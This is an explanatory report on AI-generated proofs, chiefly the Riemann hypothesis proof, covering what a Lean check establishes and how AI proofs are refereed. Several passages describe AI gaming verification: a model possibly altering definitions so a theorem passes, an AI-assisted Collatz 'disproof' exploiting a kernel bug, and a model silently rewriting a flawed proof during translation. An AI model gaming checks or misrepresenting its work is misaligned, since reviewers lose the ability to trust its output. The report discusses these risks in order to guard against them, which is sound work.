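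Alpöge acknowledged that he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. He had little experience with some of the symmetric functions it uses, and he warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing an AI summary that might make no sense. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. Number theorists could see what kind of argument it was, but Alpöge could not yet explain the details to them.

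Alpöge said that he had left out a written proof because Claude's version ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". News reports repeated the figure as the length of the proof in human language. Three days later, he wrote on X that the number was a joke, explaining, "I find big number extremely hilarious." He had assumed that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had made the text as long as possible. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which reported his explanation, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

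The announcement includes one example of this text. Its first theorem begins with the fact that a real number not equal to 1/2 must be either greater or smaller. Nobody who could follow the rest of the proof needs to read that. If a text spells out such facts as carefully as the difficult ones, it will be very long, and the steps a reader most needs to see will be hard to find.

### Cutting the code down

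The Lean code gave readers little more help. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article by Jay (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the files contained comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built up the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics not yet in Mathlib. They then tried to delete code that the main theorems never used, but could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

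Anthropic's Luke Sernau succeeded by rewriting the proof with colleagues and Claude. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, he published two new versions with the same theorem statements.

| Version | Files | Lines, including comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | 113,000 |

Without comments and blank lines, the readable version has about 300,000 lines of code and the compact one about 76,000. The readable version is longer because it has a clearer structure, extensive documentation and a guide to navigating it. Making the proof as short as possible would have made it harder to follow.

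Jay estimated from the compact version that a human-readable proof might take fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate assumes that the original code corresponded to 250,000 pages, the figure Alpöge had called a joke. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310 pages. Neither number means much, because a page of explanation doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of code.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, was writing a guide to the original proof before Sernau's versions appeared. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the guide. He used Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page one the next day. He covered only the zeta function and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the upper bound on a sum over prime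 powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves. A reader can therefore see how the proof fits together but still has to trust Lean for the hardest parts.

Experts have also begun to explain the argument to each other. On 1 December, Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Within two weeks of the release, mathematicians had a map, a partial guide and a shorter Lean proof, but no complete written proof.

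On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's argument, but these problems gave them reason to doubt it. They had no reason to doubt Alpöge's proof, even though they could hardly read it.

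### Tao's ordering

On the same day, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) starts with the one people understood best.

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. The proof had a Lean version and a paper that Tao called human-readable, even though the three had relied heavily on AI. OpenAI's agents had settled an unforced version of the Euler question in September, and the readable paper shows that the topic was not too difficult to write about clearly.

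The second proof, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without an outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's September theorem, which requires one. Tao called the paper "technically human-readable". He found the general strategy clear, but thought a properly written proof would take more work.

The strategy uses a discretely self-similar flow, which repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. If a swirl shrinks to half its size in each cycle, the equations require its speed to double and the next cycle to take a quarter as long. If the first cycle takes one second, infinitely many cycles take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed has grown without limit. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find an approximate flow of this kind, then proved that an exact one exists nearby. A mathematician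 can understand this plan before checking any of the estimates, but couldn't do so if given only an unexplained list of them.

The Riemann proof was last, because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to understand it, but pointed out that they could at least ask its human author for help. They can get less help of this kind with most of the October results, if nobody did much more than prompt a model.

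All three results had Lean proofs, so the ranking has little to do with how certain the results were. It also applies to a single day, and within a week Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite had made the Riemann proof easier to study.

### Why the proofs were hard to read

Length was the most obvious obstacle in the Riemann proof, but most of it was avoidable. Sernau proved the same theorems in less than 1% as many lines. The failed attempt to delete unused code suggests that the original was long mainly because Claude had built the necessary tools in a roundabout way. Length can't explain the trouble with OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, because mathematicians don't usually object to a proof of that length for a famous problem. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up about 130 pages, including the companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor.

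Missing motivation explains more of why these texts are hard to read. Gómez-Serrano complained that he couldn't tell which parts of the paper mattered, and Buckmaster defended his own hurried work by pointing to an introduction with the key ideas. Claude's discarded Riemann text stated an obvious fact about real numbers at the start. Even when each step in such a text is clear, the reader has to work out from the rest of the proof why the author took it.

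There is much less evidence that unfamiliar notation was to blame. Lean is unfamiliar to many mathematicians, and the Riemann code had almost no comments. But critics of the Navier–Stokes and six-sphere papers haven't mentioned invented symbols or words with strange new meanings in print. Human authors can also make their work hard to read in this way. Roberts recalls Shinichi Mochizuki, who in 2012 released four papers on a new framework that he said proved a major conjecture about whole numbers. Experts struggled with the papers for years, even after workshops about them, and Roberts argues that Mochizuki could and should have rewritten them more clearly.

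Haste contributed to nearly every case. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper three days after the agents found the proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge released their September papers early because of OpenAI. Alpöge announced the six-sphere result because he was too excited to wait, and he held the Riemann proof for only a few days. The Euler paper that Tao ranked first suggests that AI-assisted authors can write for people when they make the effort, but it is only one example, and its argument may also have been easier to explain.

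Some of the difficulty came from the authors' choices. Alpöge made his unpublished text longer for fun and then released only the Lean code. OpenAI could have released fewer results in October and had specialists rewrite them first. It said it published the Navier–Stokes proof partly to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and a correct proof is enough for that purpose. The models could write more clearly when people asked them to. Rubinstein produced his first draft with AI tools in about a day, and Claude helped write Sernau's readable version.

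The Riemann proof would be hard to follow even if it were well written. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University in France, said it basically contains all the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of that material well, and Alpöge did not. He expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, and until they try, nobody can say how much of the background it needs. Experts reading OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper probably had less trouble with the mathematics, because they already knew the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

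### Is any of this neuralese?

The papers use English and mathematical notation, and the formal proofs are valid Lean code, so the published proofs are not neuralese in either sense. Mathematicians can read each line, at least in principle, but they have trouble seeing which lines matter and why the argument proceeds as it does.

The models' internal reasoning may have been much stranger, but the companies have published very little of it. OpenAI's paper may lack motivation for its steps because the agents reasoned in a form that people can't follow, and the explanation disappeared when a model turned the result into English, but this is an inference. A model, like a person, can also reason in plain English and still write a bad paper. Training that rewards complete and correct proofs might be enough to make a model spell out every step without explaining which ones are important.

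The available evidence gives only weak hints about how readable the AIs' intermediate reasoning was. Codex could collect useful ideas from thousands of agents and pass them to others, so another OpenAI model could use the agents' intermediate results, though a mathematician might not have understood them. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and could follow it until near the end, so much of what Claude told him must have been readable. But those messages were written for a user, so they don't show what Claude's chain of thought looked like.

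OpenAI could test the suspicion by comparing the agents' records with the paper. If the records explain in plain language why the agents chose each step, the explanation was left out when the paper was written. If the records become unreadable at the points where mathematicians get stuck in the paper, the case for a link would be much stronger.

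## What does a Lean check of an unreadable proof establish?

A Lean check examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a model found that proof through unreadable notes, through vectors or by luck. People can therefore decide whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is true without seeing OpenAI's records. If the check works as intended, it establishes that a particular formal statement follows from a few axioms. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that nothing went wrong with the check.

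### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is an expression. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If *f* is such a function and *p* is a proof of P, then *f*(*p*) is a proof of Q. To check *f*(*p*), Lean's kernel only has to confirm that *f* accepts proofs of P and that *p* is one. If *p* proves something slightly different, the kernel rejects the expression. The proof of a major theorem contains an enormous number of steps, but each must follow one of a small set of rules like this one.

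People and models rarely write out these expressions in full. In the earlier proof about odd numbers, the command `ring` ran a program that generated the algebraic steps. If that program had a bug and produced steps for *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 2)², the kernel would reject them. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, Lean's creator, explains that the part of Lean that turns a user's code into full expressions is deliberately untrusted, and the kernel has to catch any bad expression by itself.

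The same reasoning applies to all the work done before the code was written. Lean would reject a false step that came from a model's private shorthand, and the kernel could confirm a valid proof that came from it without anyone decoding the shorthand.

### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean check has to trust the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, the kernel and the computer that ran it.

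It is easy to get the statement wrong. Kevin Buzzard, who writes a blog about formal mathematics called Xena, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and claims that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is never equal to *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so its negation has a very short proof:

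```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat_is_false :
    ¬ (∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n) := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Here `h` is the assumption that the statement holds. The last line applies it to 0, 0, 0 and 3, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic. Someone could truthfully say that Lean checked this proof, but the proof does not disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive integers.

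A bad definition can also make a theorem trivially true. Suppose a file defines a "calm fluid" by conditions that no fluid can satisfy. Any statement that begins "for every calm fluid" is then true, because there are no calm fluids that could be counterexamples.

Something less extreme may have happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, includes one about a claimed solution based on a mostly AI-generated formal statement. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, partly because each solution came with a real number *T*. If *T* is how long the solution lasts, the statement may have required the fluid to stay smooth only for a limited time. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that smooth solutions exist for a short time, and the prize problem asks whether they last forever.

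Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. Buzzard looked at the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that the code covered the conjecture. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that even if the statements match, checking the code does not show that the written argument is correct.

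### Old definitions and new ones

A problem already stated in Mathlib is much less exposed to these mistakes, because a wrong definition is likely to cause trouble when people try to prove familiar facts about the object. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how Mathlib acquired its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes. An AI proof of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore rely on definitions that had already been used to prove a well-known result.

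In a new field, the definitions may be as new as the proof. Buzzard notes that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, needed over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Someone has to read those lines to know what a proof of the statement would establish. If the same AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, it might change a definition to make the theorem easier to prove, by accident or because its training rewards a successful check.

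Definitions used only inside the proof are less dangerous. Suppose Claude had defined a theta lift incorrectly in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the kernel still accepted every step. The hypothesis would still be true, because its statement doesn't mention theta lifts. The mistake would only mislead people who studied the code to learn about theta lifts.

### Axioms, kernels and hardware

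Lean proofs normally use up to three axioms beyond the rules of Lean's logic. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. Hales cites a 1997 result that ordinary set theory can be translated into a logic like Lean's. The same result shows that a version of that logic can be translated back if set theory also includes certain very large infinite sets. So trusting Lean's logic is not very different from trusting the usual foundations of mathematics.

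A proof can add its own axioms, so an author could assume the theorem instead of proving it. Lean's placeholder `sorry` similarly accepts a claim without a proof. An author can have an honest reason to add an axiom, such as relying on an earlier theorem that nobody has formalised yet. But Jason Rute, in a discussion in Zulip Chat Archive (2025), argued that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, so added axioms are one of the easier things to check for.

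Hardware is the least worrying of the five. A memory fault could in principle make Lean accept a proof it should reject, but the same fault is unlikely to happen on many different machines.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number *N* and repeatedly replace it with *N*/2 when it is even and 3*N* + 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. But the proof depended on a bug in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. The kernel discarded part of an expression without checking it, which allowed an invalid step.

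Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from `False`, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Kumar's proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. nanoda checked the piece that the official kernel discarded, but a different bug made a week-old version accept it. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Two checkers protect well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to get past both, but less well against an AI system that can search for an invalid proof that both accept.

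Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was pessimistic about independent checkers. They need the complete proof in a form they can read, which can take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, provides some evidence in their favour. With help from an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, developers found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But the developers were looking for those bugs, so this does not show a second checker stopping a false proof that someone had already announced.

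Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug, since fixed, made Lean display a nonsense proof of the theorem as checked.

In October, Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs by adding two checkers with mathematical guarantees. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote both the first checker, con-leche, and a proof that it is sound. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

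The guarantee is somewhat circular because the official kernel checked the soundness proof, but this would matter only if that proof depended on a kernel bug. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a working program, could also contain a mistake. The second checker, con-ron, addresses this problem. It is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method, and Rust's compiler is unlikely to contain the same error as Lean's.

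### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to treat an AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. The check must catch exploits whether or not the model meant harm, because a system rewarded for passing the check may find a loophole.

In a post published eight days before the Riemann proof, Buzzard asks whether a Lean proof's formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it relies on a kernel bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions within a day of the proof's release.

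**The statement.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

`s.re` is the real part of *s*, and the last line allows two exceptions, the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point *s* = 1. The formula for the trivial zeros uses *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the detail that spoiled the Fermat statement. The point *s* = 1 is excluded because the zeta function is infinite there in ordinary mathematics, but must have some value in Lean. A number theorist can check this definition in a few minutes and then has to trust only Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, however long the proof is.

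Compiling a very large proof can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also used a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same proof file, so a hardware fault is very unlikely to explain the result. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a build inside a sandbox also produced an identical file.

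A file can compile and still prove something other than what its label suggests. It might define its own, easier `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that instead. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing two files. According to its page on Reservoir, one contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other contains the proof. The user also lists the permitted axioms. Volunteers stated the Riemann hypothesis in a file that used only Mathlib, and both comparator and a similar tool in con-leche found that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Maier reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that its bundled Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.

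Several checkers examined the proof, including the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others written by outside developers. They worked from an export, a file that lists the proof's steps but contains no runnable code, so code hidden in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them. By the morning of 22 November, Lean's own checker had accepted every part of the library separately, and four other checkers had accepted the whole export. Some of the official kernel's slowest runs on the full export were still going that morning, according to Maier.

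These checkers are not all independent of one another. con-ron uses the same method as con-leche, and lean4lean, another of the four, follows the official kernel so closely that it had the same bug in July. But nanoda, con-leche and the official kernel are three separate programs, and con-leche has a soundness proof. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if all three had accepted an invalid proof. It is hard to think of another proof this long that has been checked so thoroughly.

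The checks worked so well partly because the problem was old and famous. Buzzard, Mathlib's contributors and dozens of volunteers will not spend a day on every AI-generated theorem. For a less famous result, people may have to rely on a model's own definitions, one successful build and a single kernel.

### Errors in proofs that people can read

Mathematicians used proof assistants to settle doubts about human proofs long before AI systems could write Lean. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, was correct, and that Peter Scholze wanted to reassure himself about one of his own results. Hales's project took about 20 years of human work. AI has made such projects much faster, as two formalisations from autumn 2026 show.

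The first was Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean and prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard examined the result in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Claude's argument works for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation covers the smaller odd primes. Lean makes it safe to combine the two, because it can check that both concern the same equation.

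The project found no mistake in Andrew Wiles's proof. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure it was right. He thought the formalisation faithfully followed the early literature and that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new from it. He was more interested in what Lean might find in other parts of number theory, where papers sometimes rely on results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down in full.

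Formal checking had more to find in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned this proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

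Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But they also had to resolve more noteworthy problems in 34 places in the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that no simple group is missing from the list.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines an unbalanced group as follows. For any group *G*, let *O*(*G*) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup *N* is normal if *gNg*⁻¹ = *N* for every *g* in *G*.) Let *t* be an element of *G* that gives the identity when applied twice, and let *C*(*t*) be the subgroup of elements *g* for which *gt* = *tg*. The group *G* is unbalanced if, for some such *t*, *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*).

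For example, the group *G* of even permutations of seven cards, the rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps, is unbalanced. Let *t* swap cards 1 and 2 and also swap cards 3 and 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 gives the same result whether it is done before or after *t*, and the three possible rotations, including the one that leaves the cards in place, form *O*(*C*(*t*)). But *G* is simple, so its only normal subgroups are itself, which has an even number of elements, and the subgroup that contains only the identity. *O*(*G*) therefore has one element and can't contain all three rotations.

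A 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) attributes the proof to Walter and gives PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, as a counterexample. Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon proved a new result that filled the gap. The theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are both true, but the published proof of a key step in both was wrong for 40 years.

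That proof contained an error even though people could read it. Unlike Lean, a human reader can accept a plausible claim without working through every case, especially if the author is an expert and the conclusion seems right. But an important theorem often survives a gap in its proof, because mathematicians have other reasons to believe it and can find another way to prove it, as they did here.

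The formal statement of the classification is less certain than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list, are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions that matter, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a faulty definition had removed a real group from the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and Lean should not have accepted a proof. But if a faulty definition added an extra group, the list would still contain every real one, and the theorem could still be proved.

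### What the check leaves out

The kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. It accepts the short induction proof about odd numbers just as it would accept one with a thousand unnecessary steps, and in neither case does the result include the growing square that makes the theorem easy to see. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought it would take years to distil its ideas.

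People can use the theorem without waiting for this. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, and they didn't need to know how Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Under Robin's inequality, the divisors of any whole number *n* greater than 5,040 add up to less than *e*^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where *e*^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880.

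Reusing the method is much harder. Mathematicians would also like to prove the Riemann hypothesis for broader families of *L*-functions than Alpöge did. To adapt his argument, they need to know which steps depend on special properties of the Dirichlet case and which would work more generally. Lean can trace how the library's roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas depend on one another, but it can't determine which dependencies are essential and which are there only because Claude happened to write the proof that way.

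## How far can the written version of an AI proof be trusted?

OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes theorem. Mathematicians who want to adapt an argument usually prefer a paper to code, but Lean checked only the code. The paper may contain mistakes that the code doesn't, because an AI system can change the argument when it translates a paper into Lean.

### The paper and its Lean version

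Bastounis and colleagues point out that "autoformalisation" covers two tasks. One is to find any valid Lean proof of a theorem, using the written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the whole text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments, without changing its meaning. In the first task, the AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the paper.

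They demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

> *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and said that both factors were nonnegative. Both claims are false. At *x* = 0 the product is −1 but *p*(0) is 1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra silently corrected it. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square can't be negative and *x* + 1 isn't negative in the range that matters. Lean accepted the result, as it should have, but anyone who took this as approval of the written proof would come away believing a false factorisation.

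In a second example, the written proof was correct and Astra replaced it with another correct one. The theorem is that if a matrix *A* is symmetric (a square table of numbers that stays the same when you swap its rows with its columns), the sum of the diagonal entries of *A*² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of *A* are nonzero, then adds up their squares. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), those entries become 2 + √5 and 2 − √5, and their squares add up to 18. Astra's Lean proof adds up the squares of the original entries without changing coordinates, and 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 is also 18. A student therefore can't tell from Lean's approval whether the change of coordinates was valid.

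Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper solves an equation by splitting a smooth function *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

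The paper's figure comes from counting powers of |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives of the solution adds *m* powers, solving the equation adds one more, and control over *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* removes *m* + 4. Each wave therefore contributes at most a constant times 1/|*k*|³. The number of frequencies of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean version has 1/|*k*|⁴ instead, which makes the sum easier to control but assumes more about *F*.

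The Lean lemma is weaker, but the Lean proof still reaches the main theorem because a smooth *F* has as many derivatives as either version needs. Elsewhere, the paper cites a published theorem to estimate the effect of pressure. The Lean code gets a different bound with an argument that doesn't use that theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code can't confirm the argument in OpenAI's paper, so the paper needs ordinary peer review. They do not say that the paper is wrong. The count above supports the paper's four derivatives, and neither of their two detailed examples is a false statement. But anyone reusing one of the paper's lemmas has to check it, even though the main theorem is secure.

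AI can help with that checking. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for discrepancies in each of the two passages, and it answered in just over three minutes each time. Confirming the differences by hand took much longer. They had also told Astra that they were concerned about the translation, and saying so might encourage false alarms.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim on theoretical grounds that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

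Their argument uses an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials *p* in the variables *n*, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The textbook's author picks one polynomial and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, …. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists.

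Suppose *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. Every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so *N* doesn't exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would set *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean would accept the remark. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for polynomials with at least nine *x* variables, no program can always tell whether *N* exists, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem. They also construct harder versions of the task.

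This is a worst-case result that has little bearing on ordinary papers. No single program can give the right answer for every polynomial, but many individual cases are easy, including the one above. Similarly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but AI systems still prove theorems. A paper that defines the smallest number with some property should also explain why such a number exists, and a translator can use that explanation. If the explanation is missing, the translator can stop and ask. The theorem covers only translators that must always either translate faithfully or declare the text untranslatable.

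The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof have a simpler explanation. The AI system had to produce code that Lean would accept, but it did not have to follow the paper line by line.

Practical failures are better evidence of the risk. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who could not find one of these formalisations without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

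### Research proofs with human referees

Many AI proofs have no Lean version. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in OpenAI's October release and found that 42% had a complete Lean proof. Buzzard later gave a higher figure of 290 results with Lean code, which may include partial formalisations or later additions. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research. These counts of withdrawals and repairs include only errors noticed by then.

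The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, so the systems can't look up the answers. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February, without a formal grading scheme. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's system six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs.

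The organisers found the answers unexpectedly hard to check. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not an organiser, described two typical errors. A model may bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, or it may cite a real theorem but claim that it proves more than it does. For example, it might apply a theorem about smooth functions to a function that is only continuous. The sentence would look normal, so a referee would have to open the cited paper to find the problem.

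Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said such errors are easy to miss because a person who knew what all the words in the proof meant would not make them. Referees often take fluent technical writing as a sign that the author has mastered the basics, so they spend less time on the routine steps, but with an AI proof they have to check those steps too.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round, a more formal test of four systems on ten problems. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams built the other three on publicly available models. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises the results, and this survey discloses that nine of its authors developed or led one of the systems. One run failed, which left 39 proofs, and at least two specialists refereed each. For seven of the problems, at least one proof was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions.

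Choosing the best of four proofs makes the systems look more reliable than they would to someone with a single proof to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for AI graders. It excluded one system because that system's proofs had so many errors, which left 16 proofs. The referees had found a total of 24 errors in 13 of them. Some of those 13 may have needed only minor revisions, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that the main idea failed.

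A third round followed in October, with five systems and ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours for all ten and no human help. The organisers counted the work of reading an incorrect proof as part of the evaluation. A wrong proof that takes a specialist a week to refute wastes much more time than an admission that the system couldn't solve the problem.

### AI graders

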